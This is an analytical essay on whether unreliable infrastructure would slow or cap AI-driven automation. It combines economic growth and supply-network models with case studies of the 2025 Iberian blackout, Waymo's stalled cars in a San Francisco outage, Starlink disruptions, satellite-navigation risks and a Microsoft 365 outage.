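Gans and Goldfarb conclude that widely used measures of job risk overstate how many people AI will displace, because those measures add up tasks as if they were separate. Partial automation can even raise pay, since it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even while machines improve smoothly. A long period with little change would therefore be weak evidence of a permanent limit on automation, because firms could still suddenly automate the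 remaining human tasks.

The last worker is also a partial backup. In the example with one machine, the worker can go back to doing all three tasks when the machine breaks down, so output falls from 40% to 22% instead of to zero, as it would at a firm that had automated the last task. The model treats machine quality as a fixed number, which suits a routine error rate better than a rare long outage, so the firm's calculation leaves out the value of this backup.

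*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also builds on Kremer's theory but focuses on the order of tasks. In its model, the gains from automation depend on both how many tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in the workflow. Two firms with equally capable machines could therefore automate at different speeds because they organise their work differently.

### A ceiling or a delay

A few tasks that never pass the firm's test could limit the output of the whole economy. Economists call such tasks weak links if other tasks cannot make up for them. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At any value below one, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

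Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and making all software tasks infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

Their rule for automating a task resembles the rule for the single firm. A firm uses a machine when

machine productivity ÷ rental price of the machine ≥ worker productivity ÷ wage

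Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate term for outages, but downtime would lower machine productivity. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved relative to workers by at least 3.6% a year. At that rate, a machine that stands idle a tenth of the time would reach the switching point about three years late. The delay would be shorter if wages rose faster than machine prices. This estimate of the delay counts only the machine's lost working time, whereas in the earlier example, damage to the firm's sales made each failed hour far more expensive.

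The 3.6% figure is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by having ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and the same downtime could cause a much longer delay.

Jones and Tonetti then compare three futures. In one, machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In another, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth may or may not explode. In the third, some tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks did, infinitely productive machines in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

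The third future has the ceiling that the claim about fragile infrastructure needs, if unreliability is why people keep those tasks. But Jones and Tonetti choose the share of tasks that people keep to show what would follow from it. Their model does not predict whether such tasks exist or explain why failures in particular would create them.

It would take a long time to tell from growth figures which future lay ahead. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at their historical pace across the private sector, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they instead assume that every industry behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still require people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real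 economy, but the contrast between the scenarios is still useful.

These numbers come from a preliminary version dated March 2026. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario and argues that even this is far too low. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that automation would happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

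The permanent ceiling also gives firms a strong incentive to automate past it. In that scenario, capital's share of income falls to zero, so the people doing the last tasks eventually receive nearly all of the economy's income. A firm that could replace them would save almost its entire cost of production, so by the single firm's rule it would tolerate very long outages to do so. Failure costs could protect those last jobs only if the losses from outages grew along with the wages.

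*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how investment might remove weak links. When tasks complement each other, capital goes disproportionately to tasks where machines have little data to learn from, so machines catch up in those tasks and automation rises steadily until it covers everything. If tasks can easily replace each other, investment may instead concentrate on the tasks machines already do well, and automation could stop at a small set. Complementarity therefore makes weak links more damaging but may also attract the investment that fixes them. If unreliable tasks attract investment as data-poor tasks do, fragility would only delay full automation.

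None of this tests whether people would reverse automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that a task never returns to people once machines do it, which they defend as plausible over periods of a decade or more.

Their historical estimates give some idea of how much an economy might lose by refusing further automation. If private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The figure falls to 57% under a lower elasticity of 0.1. The loss from refusing to automate a few critical tasks would presumably be much smaller at first, but in this model it grows as every other task improves.

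### Larger failures alongside growth

An economy can keep growing and automating while its worst failures get bigger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can be very costly. His example is a malicious user hacking the financial system with a powerful AI.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) explains why an industry's size is a poor guide to the damage its failure would do. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard result, a small fall in an industry's productivity reduces national output in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so by that rule equal shocks to the two would do equal harm.

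Baqaee and Farhi show that the rule works for small shocks but can fail badly for large ones. As electricity becomes scarcer, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, because factories and offices have few ways to work without it. Walmart is easier to replace, because its shoppers can go to another store.

Their simplest energy model can illustrate the difference. Suppose that every industry uses electricity, that it accounts for 4% of income, and that nobody can quickly produce more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5 between electricity and labour, the loss of output would be:

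| Electricity still available | Loss if the 4% share told the whole story | Loss when other inputs replace electricity poorly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 26% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |

The two estimates are close for a moderate shortage but far apart for a near-total one. A lower elasticity would increase the losses. Real blackouts also differ by place and duration, so the table shows how losses grow as the shortage deepens and does not forecast any particular blackout.

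The losses from a shortage also depend on how many industries use the input. If only some industries need electricity, households can buy more from the others, but that isn't possible when every industry needs it. AI could become such a universal input, and keeping some industries free of it would leave households something else to buy if it failed. However, Baqaee and Farhi find that losses shrink greatly when workers can move to the industry in trouble and raise its output. General-purpose robots might move between jobs faster than people do, unless the failure had disabled the robots too.

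They estimate that allowing for these effects raises the cost of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. In their simulations of the American economy, ordinary fluctuations in individual industries cost between 0.2% and 1.3% of output. Losses of this size would hardly outweigh the gains from automation. But these estimates are weak evidence about a failure deeper than any in the data, where the formula predicts that losses rise fastest.

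Damage also grows as it passes through the supply chain. Firms spend about half of their revenue on goods from other firms, according to *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, so a firm that loses output leaves its customers short of inputs. Whether the supply chain keeps working depends on how much each firm spends on protecting itself.

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models that spending. Each firm needs several specialised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Firms can spend money to raise the probability that each supply relationship works. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working relationship with a supplier that can also produce. The same condition applies to each supplier down the chain.

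Under these rules, long supply chains can collapse suddenly. The following table applies the rules to an invented economy where every product needs two inputs and each input has two possible suppliers.

| Chance that each relationship works | Firms able to produce, 1 layer of suppliers | 5 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 92% | 74% | less than 0.1% |

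With fifteen layers, a drop from 90% to 85% looks manageable, but the next drop of the same size stops nearly everything. Elliott and colleagues call this kind of threshold a precipice. An economy near a precipice can cope with a fire at one factory, because other suppliers step in, but it can't survive a slight weakening of every supply relationship at once. They say this kind of weakening happened with the delays and congestion of the COVID-19 pandemic. A software fault that made every firm's deliveries a little less dependable would be the same kind of shock.

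A government planning for everyone's benefit would never choose to operate at the precipice, because a little extra spending there would prevent a huge loss. Private firms can end up there because, as with the clerks, each firm pays for its own relationships but much of the benefit goes to others, in this case firms further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues show that this happens over a range of costs and profits.

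Supply networks are fragile at intermediate levels of productivity. When a network is very productive, firms have enough to lose that they invest in keeping it well away from the point of collapse. When productivity is too low, they can't sustain the network at all. Automation could therefore make supply chains safer if it made production much more profitable. But it could make them more fragile if it encouraged products with more inputs and longer chains, as Kremer's model suggests it might. If one product is fragile, every product that depends on it becomes fragile too.

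Backups are very effective in this model. In the invented economy where relationships are 80% reliable, giving every firm a third possible supplier for each input raises the share of working firms from almost none to 98%. But Elliott and colleagues assume that relationships break down independently, so the third supplier would protect much less against common-cause failures.

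## Power grids and satellites: incidents and modelled losses

Extra suppliers protect an economy only if they don't all fail at once. The power stations of mainland Spain and Portugal belonged to many companies and ran on sunlight, wind, water, gas and uranium, but on 28 April 2025 they failed together. Both countries lost all grid electricity about half a minute after the first large disconnection. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over twenty years and the first of its kind.

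### The Iberian blackout

A panel of 49 experts traced the collapse to high voltage. An alternating-current grid carries the power that runs appliances and reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. The voltage rises if a region has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, and lightly loaded lines make this worse.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Shortly after noon, the grid's voltage and frequency swung up and down in two separate episodes. The Spanish and French operators followed a joint procedure that calmed the swings but lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Because voltage had been low during the swings, the Spanish operator had disconnected some of its shunt reactors,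 which are large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Staff had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest before the blackout.

At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Protective equipment disconnected each plant to protect it from high voltage, but each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected. This was a cascading failure in which the remaining plants had more reactive power to absorb, rather than more customers to supply.

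By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was losing synchronisation with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic defences cut off customers, as they normally do when generation falls short, but this could not fix the high voltage, and it removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. The whole peninsula lost power within another ten seconds.

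The panel found no single root cause. The grid had many latent defects. Spain let its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spain's higher limit left little margin before plants disconnected themselves. Many renewable plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they could not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants broke the rules on absorbing reactive power and faced no penalty for it. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, at least ten of the disconnections did not comply with the requirements, and some plants tripped instantly on voltage measured in the wrong place.

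According to an extract from the panel's full report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), none of the earlier oscillations violated the criteria of the official scale for grid incidents. Even the final surge was too short to count as a voltage violation, because it stayed more than 10% above the nominal level for 16 seconds and the scale requires over 30.

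Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. Restoring supply was slow because most power stations need electricity to start. A few, mainly hydroelectric, can start without outside supply, which is called a black start. Operators used these to power small islands of the grid, then joined the islands together with help from France and Morocco. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight such islands by 15:30, after some failed attempts. Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. By 07:00 the next morning, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, had restored 99.95% of demand.

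At least eight people may have died because of the blackout. Some inhaled fumes from a generator, and a woman in Portugal died after her home ventilator's battery ran out. Rescuers helped about 35,000 stranded rail passengers. Spain's employers' organisation put the economic loss at €1.6 billion, or about 0.1% of the country's annual output.

If a 16-hour blackout happens once in twenty years, it adds 48 minutes a year to average downtime, which is compatible with 99.99% availability. This average understates the harm of a national blackout, because people can plan around ordinary local power cuts much more easily. Even so, an average this low makes it hard to argue from this blackout alone that a modern economy can't run on fragile infrastructure.

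The blackout is also mixed evidence about automation. Automatic protection at the power plants drove the cascade faster than any person could have intervened, but the reactors that might have prevented it were idle because people had to switch them manually. Most of the panel's 21 recommendations concern better control, and the panel wants generators to regulate voltage automatically. It also recommends regular black-start tests, which according to Digital Substation means every three years or after significant changes to equipment. Portugal's government decided to keep one black-start plant available until at least 2030 and to add black-start capability at two or more dams.

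The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government denied that either was to blame. The dispute was about how to generate electricity, so it could have led Spain to move away from solar power without reducing anyone's dependence on the grid.

Two months earlier, over 90% of Chile's population had lost power after a fault in electronic and software protection systems disconnected a high-voltage line. As in Spain, equipment meant to contain faults had helped to spread one. The president declared a state of emergency and an overnight curfew. About 94% of households had electricity again the next day.

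### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

A smaller power cut in San Francisco disrupted machines that had a manual fallback. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that repairs were still going on two days later. Hundreds of traffic signals went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of the affected intersections.

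Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by its own count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS (the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School). Waymo suspended the service and, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025), pulled its cars off the road. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. That explanation is reasonable, but Waymo's cars also obstructed traffic, and the Stanford commentary observed that some of them were blocking each other.

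The problem with the checks was capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control room can answer 600 requests an hour and usually gets 300. An outage that triples the requests to 900 adds 300 to the queue every hour. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will sit in the road for an hour. Manual fallback like this works well when cars need help one at a time, but a common cause can leave the whole fleet needing help at once.

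Waymo responded with more automation. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported plans to strengthen the software for power cuts. Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reported that the update would tell cars about an outage so that they could drive more decisively. Waymo had designed its confirmation process when the fleet was small. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, said, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He and Missy Cummings, another specialist in the field, wanted operators to need extra permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size.

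The incident did not stop Waymo from growing. In February 2026 the company announced that it had raised $16 billion and planned to enter more than twenty new cities that year. Investors evidently thought the fault was fixable. The investment is weaker evidence of what passengers thought, and they could take buses or taxis or walk that day.

### Starlink: a fault and a decision

SpaceX's Starlink network sends internet traffic through thousands of satellites, so losing any one of them hardly matters, but they share control software. On 24 July 2025 almost the whole service failed. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage* (2025) quotes a company vice president who blamed a failure of the internal software that operates the core network. SpaceX had launched more than 8,000 Starlink satellites since 2020, and the service had more than 6 million users in roughly 140 countries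 and territories. Most users had service again after two and a half hours, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised to fix the root cause.

Ukraine's army lost part of the same service in October 2026 without a fault. A defence ministry source cited in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason for Starlink disruption* (2026) said that SpaceX imposed a speed limit of 160 km/h on military terminals without warning on the night of 14 October. Terminals that moved faster lost their connection, and some units had dropouts at as little as 72 km/h. Drones were affected most. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds and cancelled missions.

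The restrictions lasted more than a week. When normal speeds returned, Musk acknowledged throttling the service and said Ukraine had broken the terms of a civilian product by using it for offensive strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026). He also said the US government controlled any changes to Starshield, the military version, so it remains disputed who ordered what.

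Ukraine's defence ministry began deploying backup channels and opened talks with SpaceX, the United States and NATO partners. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy welcomed the return of the old speeds. The army had good reason to distrust the supplier, but nothing else could do the job as well during the war. Engineers can't repair this kind of failure, because nothing is broken. A fully automated economy could also stop while all its technology still worked, if the owner of an essential part chose to stop it. Governments are more likely to worry about that than about a software bug.

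### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false ones (spoofing). The systems that send these signals are called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), and the best known is the American Global Positioning System (GPS).

In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of GPS interference, which Estonian officials blamed on Russia. The airport's approach procedures depended on GPS. Finnair suspended the route for a month and resumed it once the airport had an approach that used ground-based equipment instead. Larger airports generally had such equipment already, so the interference was mostly a nuisance there.

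Europe's Galileo constellation was out for longer, about six days in July 2019, because of a fault in its ground equipment, but this caused even less trouble. Few people noticed, because Galileo was still in its early phase of service and most receivers that used it also used GPS. The outage suggests that a second system helps, but it is little evidence of what would happen if both were lost. A strong jammer or a solar storm could cause that, because the two systems use similar signals at similar frequencies.

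People also depend on these satellites for the time, often without knowing it. Phone networks, power grids and financial exchanges synchronise their equipment to GPS clocks. In January 2016 an error on the ground made some GPS satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 millionths of a second. Navigation worked as usual, but telecoms equipment in several countries raised alarms for about half a day.

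### How the networks depend on each other

Electricity, telecoms and data centres each need the other two. Phone masts and data centres run on electricity. Grid operators use telecoms to monitor their lines and send instructions, and computers to process the data. During the Iberian blackout, internet traffic fell to 17% of normal as equipment lost power.

Distance and a separate grid did not always prevent disruption. The Canary Islands generate their own electricity and kept power throughout, but some of their phone networks failed that afternoon. People could not reach the emergency services for several hours, and card payments stopped in shops and restaurants. Three villages in Greenland also lost telecommunications, because their satellite link connected to a ground station on Gran Canaria and the cable to that station ran through mainland Spain.

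These loops matter most during repairs. Batteries can keep a phone mast running for a few hours, and a data centre may have enough diesel for a day or more. The networks help each other recover if power returns before these backups run out. After that, the grid's engineers start to lose the communications they need to restore power, which can turn a short outage into a long one.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas cut power to more than 4 million homes and businesses. When the grid operator cut off customers to save the grid, some sites that produced and moved natural gas lost power too, and gas-fired power stations then received less fuel. The operator later said that the grid had been minutes away from a total collapse, which might have taken weeks to reverse.

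In a fully automated economy, the repair crews would also depend on the grid. Robots need charged batteries and probably a connection to a computing centre, so a group of them would need enough stored energy and local software to begin a black start, which means restoring the first part of the grid without outside power. This looks like a solvable engineering problem, since hydroelectric stations can already start their generators without power from the grid. But somebody would have to pay for the reserve robots during the years they stood idle, and black-start attempts failed in Spain even with trained people present.

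### Data centres and the grid

Artificial intelligence adds to the strain on electricity grids. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. The global share is small, but data centres cluster in a few places, and one large site can draw as much power as a city.

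Data centres can also disconnect from the grid together. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand then dropped off the grid almost at once. The data centres' backup systems counted the dips and, after several in quick succession, switched to their own supply until staff reconnected them by hand.

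Grid operators successfully managed the excess generation and rising voltage. But much as in Spain, each site protected itself in a way that made conditions worse for the grid. The computers inside kept running, so the data centres would have recorded the event as a success.

In August 2026 Texas paused data-centre connections to its grid, so a fragile grid did slow AI, at least locally. A pause on connections holds up new data centres but leaves existing ones running, and a company that can't connect in Texas may be able to build in another state or bring its own generators. The pause was also a limit on supply. A grid operator can conclude that it can't safely add another large customer even if nobody distrusts AI and nothing has failed.

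Ireland has faced a similar limit for longer. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new connections, including a requirement that large data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand. The grid delayed these projects and made them more expensive, but they can now go ahead if they meet the terms. This is much better evidence that fragile infrastructure would slow automation than that it would stop it.

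### Losing satellite navigation for days

No country has yet lost all satellite navigation for days, so governments have commissioned economists to estimate what such an outage would cost. London Economics, a consultancy, estimated for the British government in 2023 that a 24-hour outage would cost the United Kingdom £1.4 billion and a seven-day outage £7.6 billion. Its 2017 estimate for a five-day outage was £5.2 billion. Most of the 2017 total came from road transport, shipping and the emergency services, and about two thirds of it was lost benefit to users, such as drivers' time, rather than lost economic output.

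*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), a study for the US government by the research institute RTI International, estimated that a 30-day loss of GPS would cost about $1 billion a day. The cost could be 50% higher in April and May, when American farmers plant with GPS-guided machinery and have few ready alternatives.

Relative to the size of the economy, the British daily estimate is several times the American one. Britain is unlikely to depend on satellites that much more than America does. The gap comes largely from choices about what to count and assumptions about how well people would cope, so both figures are only rough estimates.

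In the British estimates, the first day of an outage costs £1.4 billion and the next six average about £1.0 billion each, presumably because drivers find their maps and dispatchers change their routines. Other losses would grow over time. Phone networks have local clocks that keep good time for a while and then drift apart, so the networks might work normally for the first days and degrade later. Which effect is larger depends on how long the outage lasts and whether a country has backup navigation systems that don't use satellites.

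In both studies, people rather than machines adapt to the disruption. For example, a human driver without GPS can read road signs. Driverless lorries might carry on almost as before using cameras and stored maps, or they might all stop at the roadside. The estimates were not designed to distinguish these cases.

### A severe solar storm

The Sun sometimes throws out clouds of charged particles and magnetic field that disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines. In March 1989, one of these geomagnetic storms shut down Quebec's grid in about a minute and a half and left 6 million people without electricity for nine hours. The storm of September 1859, known as the Carrington event, was probably stronger, but it happened before power grids existed.

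Researchers agree that a storm of that size would cause blackouts but disagree about how long they would last. In *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013), the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. For the longest outages, Lloyd's assumed that currents induced by the storm would destroy many large transformers, which are built to order and can take a year or more to replace.

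According to a 2012 assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a severe storm would most likely have a much milder result, a voltage collapse that knocks out the grid but leaves most transformers intact. Operators could then restore power in hours or days, as they did in Quebec. The two estimates of how long the outage would last differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and only a real storm or much better data on individual transformers will settle the disagreement.

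Oughton and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Daily Economic Impact of Extreme Space Weather Due to Failure in Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, estimated the cost of a blackout per day, without estimating how long it would last. If the blackout covered 8% of the US population, the country would lose $6.2 billion a day. At 66%, it would lose $41.5 billion a day, and other countries would lose another $7 billion. On average, only about half of the cost fell inside the blackout area. The rest fell on firms that still had electricity but had lost suppliers or customers, much as supply-chain models would predict.

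Warning greatly reduces the modelled losses. A later study of Britain, also led by Edward Oughton, estimated that a once-in-a-century storm would cause losses of up to £15.9 billion with no forecasting, £2.9 billion with the forecasting available at the time and £0.9 billion with better Sun-watching satellites. Grid operators warned of a storm can postpone maintenance and reconnect spare lines. Machines could presumably do this too, so the estimates are stronger evidence for the value of preparation than for the need for people.

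### Satellite collisions

Operators of satellites in low orbit constantly steer them out of each other's way. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, December 2025) defines the CRASH Clock as the expected time until a collision if no satellite could manoeuvre or if operators no longer knew where the satellites were, for example because of a solar storm.

The calculation uses the number of objects at each altitude, their size and their relative speed. Possible collisions increase with the number of pairs, so twice as many satellites in the same space cut the expected time to about a quarter. In the version of December 2025 the clock stood at 2.8 days for June 2025, compared with 121 days for 2018, before companies launched their large constellations. If collisions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the first 24 hours is

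1 − e^(−1/2.8) ≈ 30%

The clock measures how long operators would have to regain control, and it is good evidence that this margin has shrunk. It does not measure the chance that they lose control, which may be very small, or predict what would follow a collision. One crash would create debris that threatens other satellites, but the chain reaction people often fear, in which debris causes further collisions faster than it falls out of orbit, would normally take years or decades. The clock also does not estimate economic losses, so it can't be compared with the other estimates in monetary terms.

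| Failure | Main assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GNSS in the UK (London Economics) | Complete loss for 1 day or 7 days | £1.4 billion or £7.6 billion |
| Loss of GPS in the US (RTI International) | Complete loss for 30 days | About $1 billion a day, up to 50% more in planting season |
| Solar storm in North America (Lloyd's) | Many transformers need replacing; outage of 16 days to 2 years | $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion |
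| Solar storm in the US (Oughton and colleagues) | Blackout covers 8% to 66% of the population | $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day at home |
| Satellite collision (Thiele and colleagues) | No satellite can manoeuvre | One collision expected within 2.8 days |

Only the upper estimates for a solar storm are large enough to threaten the economic case for automation. Lloyd's upper estimate of $2.6 trillion was about 15% of American output in 2013. But Lloyd's put the typical interval between Carrington-sized storms at 150 years, and over that period the loss averages about 0.1% of output a year, far less than forecasters expect automation to add. That average helps determine whether automation is worthwhile economically, but people may react to the damage on the worst day rather than to the average.

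### Short failures and long ones

Every national failure described here ended within about a day, and the people affected mostly went back to what they had been doing. These failures were too short to show whether people would do the same after one lasting a month.

Fifty years without a week-long national blackout is weak evidence that such blackouts are very rare. If they occur at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A fifty-year record with no such blackout therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/50 per year, or one every 17 years. Pooling data from many countries would tighten this limit, but dependence on electricity has grown, so the early decades may not be a good guide to the present.

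Another reason is that people get through short failures on stored supplies. Phones have charge, freezers stay cold and hospitals have diesel. A hospital with three days of fuel may get through fifty one-day outages without a problem, but that doesn't show how it would cope on the fourth day of a longer one. In Madrid, the mood on some streets was almost festive on the afternoon of the blackout. People had food at home and expected the lights to come back on.

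Outside help is also unavailable if a failure is big enough. France and Morocco sent electricity to Spain during its blackout. Hurricane Maria in 2017 caused one of the few long power failures in a rich country, and some Puerto Ricans waited almost a year for electricity. But crews, fuel and equipment came from the mainland, and many people could leave. If a fault disabled AI systems that every country used, no country could send help.

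This evidence doesn't show that people would refuse automation after a long failure. They might decide never to be so dependent again, or they might want the machines back more urgently than before, as Ukraine's army did after one week of slower Starlink, and spend money on batteries and spare transformers. Langdon Winner's proposal to disconnect some technologies on purpose would provide only a little of the missing evidence, because people would know when the disconnection would end, unlike people in a real failure.

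## Incidents caused by software updates and maintenance

Repairs and upgrades can break working systems. On 12 November 2026 a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July stopped the company's email service for almost 24 hours. About four hours after that outage ended, a problem with one router in Arkansas led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide. Neither organisation found any sign of an attack.

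### The Microsoft 365 outage

Requests to Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software, first reach gateway servers that pass them to the right service. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that many of its services can move from one to the other when something breaks. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, who blamed the outage on three things that happened to coincide.

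One was a defect in the July fix that caused lock contention under certain loads, meaning that tasks queued for a resource only one could use at a time. The queue grew until the server stopped responding. Microsoft installed the fix gradually over several weeks, and nothing went wrong for more than three months. Its load tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with few processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with many cores.

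The other two were extra traffic and offline servers. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automatic failover moved the traffic of Teams, the chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already offline because of an unrelated problem the day before. Lamanna said the gateway had enough spare capacity to cope with that loss alone. About 15 hours after the failover, when American traffic peaked, the heavier load on fewer servers triggered the defect.

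Traffic-management software then sent the frozen servers' requests to the servers that still worked, pushing them towards the same conditions. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. El Cronista (2026), which describes Microsoft's final report, applies the 80% to servers in North America, whereas Lamanna's earlier summary appears to mean the whole gateway. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure but didn't, because of what Lamanna called a separate issue, which he did not describe.

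### How the failure spread

A system can absorb some failures easily and then collapse. Suppose, for example, that ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and together they receive 800.

| Servers working | Requests per server each second | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | Spare capacity |
| 9 | 89 | Spare capacity |
| 8 | 100 | Full |
| 7 | 114 | Overloaded |
| 6 | 133 | Overloaded |
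| 1 | 800 | Overloaded |

The system can lose any two servers without users noticing. When a third fails, the remaining seven can handle only 700 of the 800 requests that arrive each second. If overloaded servers freeze, each one that freezes adds to the load on the others, until all of them have frozen without any further fault. The system could avoid this by turning away 100 requests a second, which would deny service to one user in eight but keep it running for the rest.

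A hidden defect can remove the spare capacity without anyone knowing. Suppose that each server freezes at 85 requests a second. With all ten running, each handles 80 and the system works normally. If one server fails, the load on each of the others rises to 89 and the whole system fails, although its operators believe they can lose two. Microsoft's gateway was probably closer to this example, since the company had counted on spare capacity that the defect made unusable.

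Restarting is hard for the same reason. The first server to come back would face all 800 requests, plus those that had piled up during the outage. Operators must either restart at least eight servers together or hold back most of the traffic until enough are running. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, waiting traffic immediately overloaded Microsoft's restored servers, and engineers eventually repaired large blocks at a time, in some cases more than half a region.

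Dividing the servers into separate groups limits the damage. Two groups of five, each handling 400 requests a second, would each survive one failure. A second failure in the same group would stop that group, but the other would keep running. Partial failures would be more common than with the shared pool, but complete failures would be rarer. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide its systems further by making its failure zones smaller and partitioning the gateway's capacity. It will also change how Teams traffic responds to failures.

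### Slow recovery

Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to work out that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. Its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. The update first took effect on part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC the next day.

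International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. A 99.9% availability target allows that much downtime over 2.7 years.

Teams and several other services moved to the alternative gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not move, so email could not work without the faulty gateway. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a message for 24 hours, and Microsoft extended this to 48. The extension was sensible because the outage ended only ten minutes before the original 24-hour limit.

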